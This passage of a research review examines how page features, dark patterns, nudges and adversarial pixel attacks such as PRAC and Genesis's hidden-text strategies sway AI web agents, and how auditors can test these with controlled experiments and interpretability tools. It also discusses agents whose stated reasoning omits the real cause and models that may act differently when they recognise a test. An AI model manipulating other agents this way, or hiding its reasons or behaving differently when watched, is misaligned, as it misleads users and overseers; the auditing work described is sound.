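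Across thirteen recent agents, average success fell from 77.4% with the clear chart to 43.2% with the misleading one. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 83.6% to 51.4%. In 689 cases, an agent succeeded with the clear chart and failed with the misleading one, and in 616 of them (89%) the agent took the action that follows from misreading the chart. If the misleading charts had only been harder to read, more of the failures should have been irrelevant actions or timeouts.

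Ersoy and colleagues compared changes to a page's appearance with changes to its code. They made eight altered versions of a premium subscription pop-up in TrickyArena, their set of four test websites with dark patterns that an experimenter can switch on and off. Some versions looked almost the same as the original but had different code, some looked different but had similar code, and some differed in both. They tested each of six agents three times on every version.

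Three agents had always failed the task and never fallen for the pop-up, so the changes could not lower either rate. The other three completed the task less often after every kind of change. For Browser Use, code changes cut task success by 83% and visual changes cut it by 17%, which fits an agent that works mainly from HTML. DoBrowser, a browser extension, stopped falling for the pop-up after the visual changes, but it also stopped completing the task.

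DoBrowser fell for the pop-up less often after the redesign, but Ersoy and colleagues think the agents may simply have got stuck. One of the changes replaced the words on the buttons with pictures of words, which could stop an agent from working out what each button does. An auditor who recorded only how often DoBrowser fell for the pop-up would have concluded that the redesign made it safer.

### Price, ratings and nudges

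The size of a feature's effect can depend heavily on what else is on the page. Cherep and colleagues used ABxLab to test 17 models on pairs of products. When the products' ratings differed, Llama 4 Maverick was 30 percentage points more likely to choose a product if it was the cheaper one. When the ratings were equal, it was 93 points more likely. For OpenAI's o3, the effect rose from 15 points to 83.

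In a third round, the researchers kept the products with equal ratings and edited the pages so that the prices matched too. The products that used to be cheaper lost their advantage. This is a good check on the feature's name because it shows that the models had responded to the price itself, not to something that tends to go with a low price, such as a shorter description.

The effect of nudges grew in the same way. The nudges were lines of text below the product's title, such as "This product is a best seller!" On average, they raised GPT-5's probability of choosing a product by 13 percentage points in the first round, 22 when ratings were equal, and 53 when both ratings and prices were equal. The strongest nudge named the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site.

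Some of this growth would occur even if the features' effects simply added up, because a probability near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The growth is therefore not all evidence of an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. In the first round, Llama 4 Maverick had a price effect of 30 points and a rating effect of 65. If the cheaper product had the better rating in half of the pairs, the model must have chosen the cheaper product roughly 97% of the time when that product was rated higher and 33% of the time when it was rated lower.

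Converted to utility gaps with ln(P/(1 − P)), these are 3.64 and −0.72. If price and rating add up, then

price + rating = 3.64

price − rating = −0.72

so price contributes 1.46 and rating 2.18. With equal ratings, only the 1.46 remains. The model should then choose the cheaper product 81% of the time and the dearer one 19%, a price effect of 62 points. Addition therefore explains about half of the rise from 30 to 93. The rest may be a true interaction, but Cherep and colleagues also selected new product pairs for the second round, and the new pairs could account for some of it.

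The user's instructions also changed the effects. Expert nudges lost nearly all their influence when the prompt described a user who distrusts expert recommendations, but the models followed them almost every time when the user valued such recommendations highly. An effect size measured under a neutral prompt may therefore not hold when the user has stated their preferences.

An experimenter can randomise all the features at once instead of changing one at a time. This uses trials efficiently because every trial gives some information about every feature. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, did this with a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 pages with random positions and tags, and random changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They fitted a utility model in which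 each feature adds a fixed amount to a product's utility.

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to a product's utility, which multiplies its odds of selection by 2.89 (e^1.06) and raises a 10% chance to 24%. The same tag raised a 10% chance to 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered a 10% chance to between 8% and 9% for all three models tested. All three were more likely to pick products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 was more likely to pick from the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 from the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from the right-hand side.

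Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain list of product data and no images. Strong position effects remained, so they cannot come only from how the models process screenshots. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the effects.

Their utility model has no interaction terms, so it assumes that a tag adds the same utility whatever the price or rating. The ABxLab results give some reason to doubt that. Random assignment would allow interactions to be estimated from the same data, but the published weights average over them.

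Shopping rarely has a correct answer, so these experiments usually cannot show whether following a signal served the user. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) uses a game in which every option has a known value. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to see what is in them. In half of the games, the player is first offered a default basket, the one with the most prizes.

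Offering a default raised GPT-4o Mini's average score from 143 points to 179.5, and people's from 161 to 175. With the default, three other models matched GPT-4o Mini's average to two decimal places, which suggests that all four accepted it every time. Always accepting the default worked well in this game, but it would be a bad policy in a shop that sets defaults for its own profit. Cherep and colleagues also tested suggestions and a lower charge for some of the information. They found the eight models, now several generations old, much more susceptible to nudges than people were.

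### What each approach can miss

The search in *Visual Persuasion* found a feature that hardly anyone would have put on a fixed list, an open wallet with the credit cards showing, because the proposer could suggest anything it could put into words. The search also builds combinations, since most new edits start from the best photo so far. Yu and colleagues started from the original page every time and tested none of the 1,128 possible pairs of their 48 variants, so it is unclear whether a green background still helps an item whose card is already large.

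In TrickyArena, some dark patterns that never worked on an agent when used alone began to work when Ersoy and colleagues switched on others. Skyvern avoided a pop-up with guilt-inducing text on its own, but fell for it when a second pop-up and another obstructive window were also present. Browser Use ignored an advertisement asking for political donations until three obstructive windows were added, and then clicked "donate now". Testing one pattern at a time would have missed both failures. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that extra barriers confuse the agent, but this explanation is tentative because they looked closely at only these two cases.

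A search finds designs that combine several changes, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Testing one change at a time against a common baseline gives each change an effect size, but only for that baseline. It makes sense to use a search to suggest features and a controlled experiment to measure them, as long as the experiment also tests combinations of features.

### A worked example with evening light

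Suppose a search over house photos produces many winners with evening light, and the summary lists the theme as "twilight lighting". In *Visual Persuasion*, that theme covers at least two features, a sunset sky and lit windows, so an auditor can't yet conclude that the agent prefers houses at sunset. To separate the features, the auditor takes houses that weren't in the search and makes four versions of each photo, one for each combination of sky and windows. The agent then chooses between each version and the same set of rival houses, with each pair shown in both orders. The choice probabilities below are invented.

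| | Dark windows | Lit windows |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime sky | 40% | 40% |
| Sunset sky | 40% | 70% |

Here the sunset alone does nothing, and neither do the lit windows. Together they add 30 percentage points, perhaps because lit windows are hard to see in daylight. The interaction is the effect of the sunset with lit windows minus its effect with dark ones:

(70 − 40) − (40 − 40) = 30 points

Simpler tests would mislead the auditor. Adding either feature alone to the original photo has no effect, so the auditor would drop the theme as a false lead. Removing either feature alone from the winning photo loses 30 points, so the auditor would credit the two features with 60 points in total, twice the real gain. Even the full experiment is misleading if the auditor reports only averages. The sunset's average effect is 15 points, but it adds 30 points when the other feature is present and nothing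 when it is absent.

Interactions take many trials to detect. Finding this one with the usual 80% power takes about 81 trials for each of the four versions, or roughly 325 in total. An interaction of 10 points would take nearly 3,000 in total. An average effect needs a quarter as many trials as an interaction of the same size, which may be one reason experimenters often report only averages.

The auditor would also need to control for other changes the edit introduces. A sunset makes the whole photo darker and warmer, so a fifth version could have a daytime sky with the sunset version's brightness and tint. Ordinary photo software also helps, because it is less likely than an image-editing model to improve the lawn at the same time.

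With more themes, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The six hotel themes have 64 combinations. The auditor could instead toss a coin to decide whether to add each theme to each photo, much as Allouah and colleagues assigned tags at random, and then use the same trials to estimate the six separate effects and the 15 interactions between pairs. Random assignment also produces photos that a search would probably have discarded, such as a lobby with gold columns and no warm light, which the auditor needs to separate the effect of the columns from that of the light.

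## Comparing the findings with evidence from inside the model

Controlled tests can establish that an agent picks a house more often when the photo shows a sunset and lit windows, but they don't show what happens inside the model between the screenshot and the click. Researchers can use interpretability methods to examine that stage, which could provide evidence that the agent relies on the feature the search proposed or point to a different one. They can also read what the agent writes about its choice, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

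### Attention weights as explanations

For each token, an attention head computes a weighted sum:

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

The α's are attention weights, which add up to 1, and each v is the content the head takes from one token. A token's contribution depends on both, so a token with a weight of 0.1 and content of size 10 contributes as much as one with a weight of 0.5 and content of size 2. A green background could change what a product card contributes without changing the weights on it. A researcher who looked only at the weights would then miss an effect that is obvious from the click rates.

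Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the words with high attention weights are the ones that matter to a model's answer. Their main models were small by today's standards, each with a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, followed by a single attention layer. They measured how much each word mattered by its gradient, which shows how much the output would change if the word's input changed slightly, and by deleting each word in turn, which is much like the reliance tests on web pages.

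The attention weights agreed only weakly with the other two measures. On film reviews, their rank correlation with gradients averaged 0.37, so the two measures put a pair of words from a review in the same order about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their correlation with the effect of deleting a word was about 0.30. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. A likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes information between neighbouring words, so a high weight on one word may reflect information from another. Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so the same problem should arise with parts of a screenshot.

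Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights of trained models. One model put a high weight on "waste" in a review that complained of "a waste of time", and gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning almost certainly negative. They found very different weights that emphasized "was" more and produced the same score. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same answer, highlighting words according to either set is a misleading explanation.

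Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced the replacement weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one. They proposed four tests:

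- Give every word the same weight and check whether accuracy falls.
- Train the model from several random starting points and measure how much the weights vary anyway.
- Pass the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation, and check whether they help it.
- Train a whole new model to give the same answers with weights as different as possible.

Equal weights made almost no difference on two sets of news texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both as test cases because the model hardly needed attention there. One of them, in which the model classifies messages as being about hockey or baseball, had the weakest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results. On film reviews, the original weights helped the simpler model. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights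 from the deliberately different model. But on hospital records of anaemia patients, the deliberately different weights worked as well as the original ones.

The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing. Those correlations are the more relevant finding for comparing attention with the results of a search, because they show that a model can put high weights on inputs it relies on little. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to which inputs matter. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a comparison in which attention weights agreed with other measures when a model worked with two texts but not when it classified one. A web agent is closer to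 the two-text case because it compares a request with a page, but its model is far larger and deeper than the ones in that comparison.

### Forcing attention onto a product

Seip and Hein approached the question from the other direction. Their method, PRAC, uses faint pixel changes to draw a model's attention to one product photo in a mock shop that displays five fashion items. All five fit the user's request, and the page shows no prices. No pixel changes by more than about 3% of its range. Within that limit, the method looks for the changes that maximise

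average over t and h of log( A(t, photo) / A(t, screenshot) )

Here t is a token from an output in which the model picks the product, and h is an attention head. A(t, photo) is the total weight that h puts on the product's photo, and A(t, screenshot) is the total weight it puts on the whole screenshot. The ratio is therefore the photo's share of the model's visual attention.

The logarithm favours changes that affect many heads over changes that affect only a few. Suppose one head gives the photo a 50% share and another gives it 1%. The ordinary average is 25.5%, but averaging the logarithms gives the same score as a 7% share in each head. Two heads with 20% each would therefore score higher.

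Across four small open models, PRAC raised the altered product's selection rate from 20.7% to 83.7%. A competing method, which altered the photo to make the model more likely to write a text choosing that product, reached 61.1%. Seip and Hein gave this method most of PRAC's technical improvements, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Part of the difference came from the competing method's focus on one particular text. When the prompt asked Qwen3-VL only for an action, without written reasoning, the competing method reached 32.5% and PRAC 80.8%. But PRAC also led by 93.3% to 60.2% with the prompt that both methods had used to prepare the photos.

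On average, the photo's share of visual attention rose from 6.4% to 21.2%. Almost four fifths of the attention still went to the rest of the screenshot, so the models had not stopped processing the other products. PRAC also tended to work better on products a model was already more likely to choose, which suggests that the product's own appeal still affected the choice.

These results are good evidence that forcing attention onto a product can change the choice, but they are not conclusive because Seip and Hein changed the pixels rather than the attention weights directly. The new pixels may also have changed the content that the heads drew from the photo, which could have caused some of the effect. A more direct test would keep the altered photo but restore the original attention weights while the model runs. If selection fell back to about 20%, the weights would be responsible.

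It is harder to say whether attention explains choices on ordinary pages. Seip and Hein ranked the five products by the attention they received and recorded the rank of the one the model chose. If choices were unrelated to attention, the average rank would be 3, the mean of 1 to 5, although Seip and Hein give 2.5. On unaltered pages, the average rank ranged from 1.43 for Kimi-VL to 2.19 for EvoCUA, so the models tended to choose products that received more attention.

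But the choice could also have caused the attention. Seip and Hein measured attention from text in which the model picks a product, and to name a product the model needs to use the part of the page about it. The product's position could also affect both the attention and the choice, since most of these models favour the first product on the page.

On unaltered pages, the gap in attention between the most-attended product and the next was usually larger when Seip and Hein counted the whole card, including its text, than when they counted only the photo. With PRAC, the gap was larger for the photo alone in all four models, so the forced choices may depend on the photo in a way that ordinary choices do not. The forced choices also depend on fine pixel patterns. Saving the photos as JPEG files of ordinary quality, which would leave a green card or a sunset visible, cut the rate for Qwen3-VL from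 93.3% to 21.6%, although photos prepared with compression in mind kept more of their effect.

Some newer models have fewer attention weights to examine. In Qwen3.5-9B, three of every four layers use a different mechanism, so an explanation of the model's choices based on its attention weights would leave out most of its layers. PRAC still raised selection from about 24% to 67% by targeting the layers that do have attention weights.

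### Attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and steering

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, gives each part of the input a score for its effect on the output. If an agent is choosing between houses A and B, a simple map can use the gradient of the difference between their scores:

attribution of pixel i = ∂(score of A − score of B) / ∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of the pixel. Another kind of map covers one region at a time and records how the output changes.

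If a search suggests that the agent favours evening light, the map should highlight the sky or the windows. If it highlights a garden path instead, the image editor may have changed the path too, and the auditor has another explanation to test. But a map shows only where something mattered. A highlighted window might matter because it is bright, because it suggests that someone is at home, or because it makes the house stand out from the sky. If the edit removed something, such as power lines, the map can only mark where it used to be.

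A sparse autoencoder approximates the activations a in one layer as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f is its strength on the current input. Training penalises both the approximation error and the sum of the strengths, so only a few directions are active at once. Researchers then name each direction, for example "sunset", by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

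Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

new a = a + c × d

A positive c strengthens the property, and a negative c weakens it. If "sunset" is a good name for the direction and the agent relies on sunsets, adding the direction while the agent views a daytime photo of a house should make it choose that house more often.

These tools could help to explain the green card's effect on GLM-4.1V. One possibility raised earlier is that the card resembled the highlight that shops put on recommended products. If so, and if an autoencoder has a direction that responds to "recommended" labels, three things should be true:

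1. The direction is more active when the card is green.
2. Removing it from the activations eliminates most of the green card's advantage.
3. Adding it when the card is plain makes the agent choose that card more often.

If removing the direction cut clicks on the green card from 77% to 35% and left the plain card at 28%, the direction would account for 42 of the 49 points between the two cards, or 86% of the effect. If the direction became more active but removing it did not change the click rates, the model would be representing the resemblance without using it to choose a card.

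These tests can fail in several ways. The direction might respond to any coloured box, in which case "recommended" is the wrong name for it. Several directions might represent the same property, so removing one would leave the effect in place. The effect might also depend on the part of the activations that the approximation leaves out. With steering, a large c can put the model into a state that no real page would produce, which is also a weakness of pixel attacks. A useful control is to push the activations equally far in a random direction. If that changes the choice just as much, the result is weak evidence about the effect of sunsets or labels.

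### Scoring methods on planted flaws

An explanation is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training an image classifier to make 12 specific mistakes. Four were set off by a small picture pasted into the photo, such as a smiley face that made the classifier answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Four depended on the style of the whole image, such as an elephant-skin texture that produced "ice cream". The other four depended on ordinary objects, such as a fork that produced "cicada" in about 31% of cases.

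Researchers tested 16 attribution tools on images that contained a pasted picture, checking whether the tools' maps highlighted it. Most did little better, if at all, than an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a photo without using the classifier. A map can therefore look sensible because it traces the objects in a photo, even if it contains little information about the classifier.

They then tested nine tools that generate images designed to produce the wrong answer, which is closer to a search for winning pages. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options after looking at the images, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools included the method behind the bee and traffic-light example, but people picked the right answer no more than half of the time with any single tool. Combining the images from all nine worked best, though not by a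 statistically significant margin.

No tool succeeded with the style triggers. This matters for web pages because warm light and colour schemes, like styles, affect a whole photo, so people may find them harder to identify than a separate object. People matched the images to the triggers better than CLIP did, which is a reason to have people check automated summaries of winning photos, although models have improved a great deal since 2023.

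Images generated to activate the classifier's internal neurons linked to the wrong answer were less useful than images generated to activate the wrong answer itself. Casper and colleagues think this is because a feature usually involves many neurons, and because many of the internal neurons had little to do with the trigger. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve the first problem.

Internal evidence was more useful for choosing what to test next. One of the new tools searches many natural pictures for those that produce activations in the classifier most similar to a generated patch's. It then pastes them into photos to see which ones cause the mistake. This automates the step in which a researcher had to think of a traffic light. An auditor with an open model could similarly look for ordinary photos with activations close to those of a winning photo, then check what they have in common.

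The tools probably perform better on the benchmark than they would in a real audit, because planted flaws tend to be unusually strong and choosing from eight options is easier than naming a feature unprompted.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated the testing of hypotheses. Their agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tries to find out which visual features an image model relies on. It needs only the model's output scores, and works in a loop:

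1. It proposes a feature, such as a classroom in the background of photos of teachers.
2. It generates or edits images to test the idea and reads the model's scores.
3. It writes a conclusion.
4. A separate language model writes descriptions of new images with and without the feature, and an image generator produces them.
5. If the two groups' scores are not far enough apart, the agent revises its conclusion and starts again.

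Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance. For example, a model might recognise a bird but give it a lower score unless there was a beach in the background. The agent's conclusions predicted the models' scores better after each round of revision, and better than the conclusions of three simpler methods did. But when GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the planted reliance, it preferred the agent's only about 60% of the time, even when that reliance was strong.

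Li and colleagues also built ten models that each relied on two features. Five required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent found both features in 80% of these cases. The other five needed either one, and the agent found both in only 20%. They think it stopped looking once it had found the first. A search for winning pages has a similar weakness. If a sunset or lit windows would each be enough to sway a web agent, adding lit windows to a photo with a sunset doesn't help, so the search won't select for them.

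The agent also did worse when the planted reliance was unusual, as in a model that recognised aprons more readily on men than on women. Li and colleagues attribute this to the assumptions of the language model proposing the ideas. The search for manipulative interfaces has the same problem when its proposer has conventional ideas about advertising.

Planting known preferences in a model would be a good way to test the search. A researcher could train an open model to favour cards with rounded corners, then ask a colleague who doesn't know this to run the search and name the preference. Repeating this with many preferences, including unusual ones and pairs planted together, would show how often the search finds the right answer and which kinds of feature it tends to miss.

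### What the agent writes about its choice

Yu and colleagues compared how often each agent clicked the edited item with how often its reasoning mentioned that item. The table shows averages across the five sites for three of the agents, including UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate interfaces.

| Agent | Version of the item | Clicks | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | Original | 36.4% | 64.8% |
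| | Orange background | 49.6% | 66.8% |
| | Cyan background | 48.8% | 64.4% |
| | Dark blue background | 47.3% | 79.0% |
| | Moved to the sidebar | 5.5% | 45.0% |
| GLM-4.1V | Original | 28.0% | 41.4% |
| | Yellow background | 64.0% | 32.6% |
| | Moved to last place | 3.0% | 32.7% |
| UI-TARS | Original | 25.6% | 55.6% |
| | 24-pixel type | 40.9% | 58.0% |
| | Strong blur on the photo | 18.8% | 55.6% |
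| | Moved to the sidebar | 6.0% | 15.5% |

Clicks and mentions both fall when the item moves somewhere less prominent, probably because the agent often never considers it. This shared fall accounts for much of the general agreement between the two measures. Colour has less consistent effects. Of the five most successful backgrounds for OpenAI's agent, only the three blue ones led to substantially more mentions, although Yu and colleagues write that all five did. The other two, orange and cyan, raised clicks by more than 12 points but barely changed mentions. For GLM-4.1V, yellow more than doubled clicks while mentions fell. Mentions can therefore help show that an agent overlooked an item, but they are a poor guide to why it chose one.

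A better test would remove the reason the agent gives. If an agent writes that it picked an air fryer for its high rating, the experimenter can give every air fryer the same rating and rerun the trial many times. If the choice stays the same, the rating wasn't necessary. The experimenter can also change the background colour and record how often the agent mentions colour when its choice changes.

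A model can easily produce reasons for a recommendation, as Seip and Hein's method of preparing text for their attack suggests. They took a passage in which the model recommended one product, replaced the product's name with another product's name, and had the model continue. The result was a natural-sounding recommendation of the second product. In their published example, the reasons are the shoe's design, comfort and brand reputation, which could apply to almost any shoe on the page.

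Asking a model to reconsider its choice also gave mixed results. After PRAC had influenced a choice, Seip and Hein asked the model to reflect critically on whether the product was the best one visible. This reduced the selection rate from 93.3% to 66.6% for Qwen3-VL, but only from 82.5% to 82.3% for GLM-4.6V.

Asking an agent for its reasoning can change its choice. When Seip and Hein's prompts asked only for an action, the models often picked whichever product came first. Their choices depended less on position when the prompts asked for reasoning. An auditor who asks for an agent's reasons may therefore be studying behaviour that differs from the agent's behaviour in normal use.

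An agent can also recognise a trick and still fall for it. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin and colleagues recorded the case mentioned earlier, in which an agent called a consent question deceptive and then gave the answer that shared the user's data. They also found that dark patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more before acting. Protective instructions in the prompt reduced the problem only partly and inconsistently. These were mostly models from 2025, but the results show an auditor can't treat a correct description of a trick as evidence that the agent will avoid it.

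Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, assesses how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate, based on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis. Choosing an air fryer takes little reasoning, so a capable agent could probably do it without writing any down. If the agent's text doesn't mention a card's colour, that is only weak evidence that colour had no effect.

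An agent's written reasoning is still an easy source of hypotheses. For example, if an agent keeps mentioning a delivery date and no search has varied it, the date is worth testing.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | What it can support | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page search with controlled tests | The agent's choices on edited pages | Changing this feature changes the choice | Missing features that nobody proposed, or giving a feature the wrong name |
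| Attention weights | The model's internals | The model drew more on this part of the page | Ignoring the content drawn, or mistaking a result of the choice for its cause |
| Attribution maps | Internals for gradients, or output scores for covering regions | This region affected the output | Tracing outlines, or showing where without showing why |
| Sparse autoencoders | Internals, and activations from many inputs | The model represents this property | Giving a direction a name that is wrong or too broad |
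| Steering | The ability to change activations | This direction can change the choice | Putting the model into a state that no real page produces |
| Stated reasoning | The agent's written output | The agent gave this reason | Leaving out a cause, or giving a reason that made no difference |

When two methods seem to disagree, they may be measuring different things. For example, a green card may get more clicks without drawing more attention. A conflict between a controlled test and a steering experiment is more informative. If sunset photos affect the agent's choice but steering along a direction labeled "sunset" doesn't, the label may be wrong, or the agent may be responding to something else in the photos, such as their brightness. The auditor can then test brightness separately.

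Internal methods are unlikely to fully explain an agent's choice soon. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, described the team's shift towards work that researchers can test on specific tasks with current models.

One of the talk's examples is Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested. This matters for page searches too, because an agent that recognises a mock shop as a test might choose differently in a real one. Clicks in the mock shop can't reveal whether the agent recognises the test, and the agent may not mention it in its reasoning. If researchers could find a direction that represents being in a test, they could suppress it and check whether the agent still prefers the winning page.

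Only people with access to a model's activations can run that experiment. An auditor of a closed commercial agent would need the developer's help or would have to study an open model instead. An auditor who uses an open model should first check that it responds to the feature in the same way as the commercial agent on the same pages. Even then, the two models may make the same choice through different internal processes.

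## Testing whether the patterns hold for other models and later versions

A controlled test shows what one agent relies on. To find out whether other models rely on the same thing, an auditor can show the winning pages to models that the search never used. If models from several companies are more likely to choose a house shown in evening light, the cause is probably something they share, such as similar training photos or a taste learned from people. If only one model favors such houses, the cause is more likely specific to that model.

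Both conclusions have exceptions. An edit that makes the offer look better, such as inventing a swimming pool, should sway any model that reasons sensibly, so it can transfer between models without showing that they share a preference. An apparent quirk of one model can also come from its scaffold, so an auditor comparing models should run them all in the same scaffold.

### Nine models and one judge

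In *Visual Persuasion*, Gemini 3 Flash was the only judge during the searches, but nine models chose between the final photos. The table shows how often each model picked each method's final photos over the other two methods' photos.

| Model choosing | VisualTextGrad | VisualFeedbackDescent | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 13% | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14% | 59% | 77% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 19% | 56% | 77% |
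| Gemini 3 Flash (the judge) | 14% | 60% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 57% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17% | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 63% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 68% | 54% |

Three models from other companies chose CVPO's photos at least as often as Gemini 3 Flash did, which suggests that CVPO did not mainly exploit quirks of Gemini 3 Flash. All nine models also ranked VisualTextGrad last, and it was the only method that never used the judge's choices to reject a photo. Selection by one model therefore seems to have produced photos that the other models also tend to choose.

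The two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, are a partial exception. Both chose VisualFeedbackDescent's photos most often, but its lead over CVPO was statistically clear only for Haiku, at 14 percentage points. For Sonnet the lead was one point, which could easily be chance. Both also chose VisualTextGrad's photos more often than the other seven models did, so their preferences seem to match the judge's less closely.

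These contests compare one method with another, so they don't show how much each model prefers an edited photo to the original. The averages reported earlier give a rough lower limit on how many models favoured the edited photos. CVPO's final photos won 70% of comparisons with earlier versions, averaged over the nine models. If three models had always chosen the final photo and the other six had been indifferent, the average would have been 67%, so at least four of the nine must have favoured the final photos.

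Two models can also choose the same photo for different reasons. One might pick the house because of the sunset and the other because of the tidy lawn. The results by model show that whole photos transfer between models. The auditor still has to test each feature on each model, because a feature's effect can reverse between models, as it did with the shade of purple that Yu and colleagues tested.

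### Borrowed strategies in *Genesis*

*Genesis* stores its attack strategies as sentences or code, so a second model can reuse those learned on the first. Zhang and colleagues built a library of strategies from 240 training tasks with one model, then used it on 600 new tasks with another. The table gives the share of tasks on which an attack succeeded within ten tries. In the top row, the program started with an empty library and built it up during the tasks.

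| Library learned on | Tested on GPT-4o | Tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tested on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No starting library | 44.5% | 36.1% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 41.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 44.9% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 38.2% | 24.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the strategies are highly transferable and exploit general weaknesses of web agents. The GPT-4o results support this, since borrowed libraries added 10 or 11 points, more than the 8.5 points from its own library. For GPT-5, borrowed libraries added about two points, which could be chance, because the standard error of a rate near 20% is 1.6 points with 600 tasks.

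A small gain can mean that the strategies do not suit the new model, or that the new model is hard to sway with any strategy. To separate these, an auditor can compare the gain with what a search on the new model itself achieves:

share carried over = gain on model B from edits found on model A / gain on model B from edits found on model B

For strategies that went from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the share is 2.2/4.7, or about 47%. Dividing by the 8.5 points that the library added on GPT-4o would give 26%, which would make the strategies look more specific to GPT-4o than they are. The share exceeds 100% for both libraries borrowed for GPT-4o. One possible reason is that the models both ran the agents and wrote the attacks, so a library from GPT-5 may contain better ideas.

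Because the attacks were hidden text, these results provide little evidence about whether a preference for a colour or a kind of light would also carry over.

### Do visible changes transfer better than faint ones?

Faint pixel changes have had mixed results on other models. PRAC, the method that draws a model's attention to one product photo, worked well on models closely related to the one it was prepared on. Seip and Hein altered photos to influence Qwen3-VL, then showed them to three models that other developers had made by training Qwen3-VL further. With prompts that asked for reasoning, Qwen3-VL chose the altered product in 94% of trials, PEARL in 93% and SEA-LION in 94%. Cosmos-Reason2 chose it in 58%, still far above the roughly 20% for unaltered photos. Seip and Hein suggest that the result depends on how much the further training changed the original model.

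They also prepared single photos on three unrelated open models at once, to find changes that might work more widely. These photos worked on all three, though their effect was 5 to 24 points smaller than that of photos prepared for each model separately. But on two closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, selection stayed within a few points of the rate for unaltered photos. Other work from 2026, however, reported that images prepared on groups of public models influenced commercial systems.

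*Visual Persuasion* and PRAC differ in too many ways for a comparison to settle whether visible changes transfer to other models and faint ones do not. PRAC's faint changes targeted the attention heads of particular models, while the search in *Visual Persuasion* could redecorate a whole hotel lobby. The papers also used different closed models and different choices, with pairs of photos in *Visual Persuasion* and a page of five products in PRAC. It is still plausible that visible changes transfer when faint ones do not, because sunsets and star ratings appear in the training data of models from different companies, while a faint pattern may depend on how one model processes pixels.

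Some visible changes transfer poorly. As a comparison for PRAC, Seip and Hein printed a plain instruction on a product's photo, telling the model to choose that product. With their most general prompt, this roughly doubled the selection rate for Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V, to 43% and 44%. For Kimi-VL, which tends to pick whichever product comes first, the rate rose only from 20% to 24%. They also tried TRAP, a method that uses an image generator and had succeeded in every case in its makers' tests. Across the four models they tested, products with TRAP's pictures were chosen slightly less often than unaltered ones, at 17.6% against 20.7%. Seip and Hein think the pictures often looked too unnatural.

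The effects of ordinary sales tactics also vary between models. *Research*, a *Harvard Business Review* article by Sabbah and Acar (2026), reports tests of eight common promotional devices on four models. Only product ratings had a consistent effect, while scarcity messages and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. The MIT Media Lab also lists ratings among the main influences in its ABxLab tests, along with order, price and nudges. But that result describes the models as a group, so some models may resist a particular nudge even if nudges have a strong average effect.

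The evidence is not enough to say that visible changes transfer better than faint noise. A fair test would run two searches on each of several models, one for visible edits and one for faint noise, and then try every successful change on all the other models. Researchers could then compare the share of each kind that still works, using the same models, products and pages for both.

### When a finding expires

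Even a well-tested finding about a closed agent can go out of date when the company replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or adds a safeguard. In *Genesis*, the attack library learned on GPT-4o helped little against GPT-5, which was harder to attack even with a library learned on GPT-5 itself.

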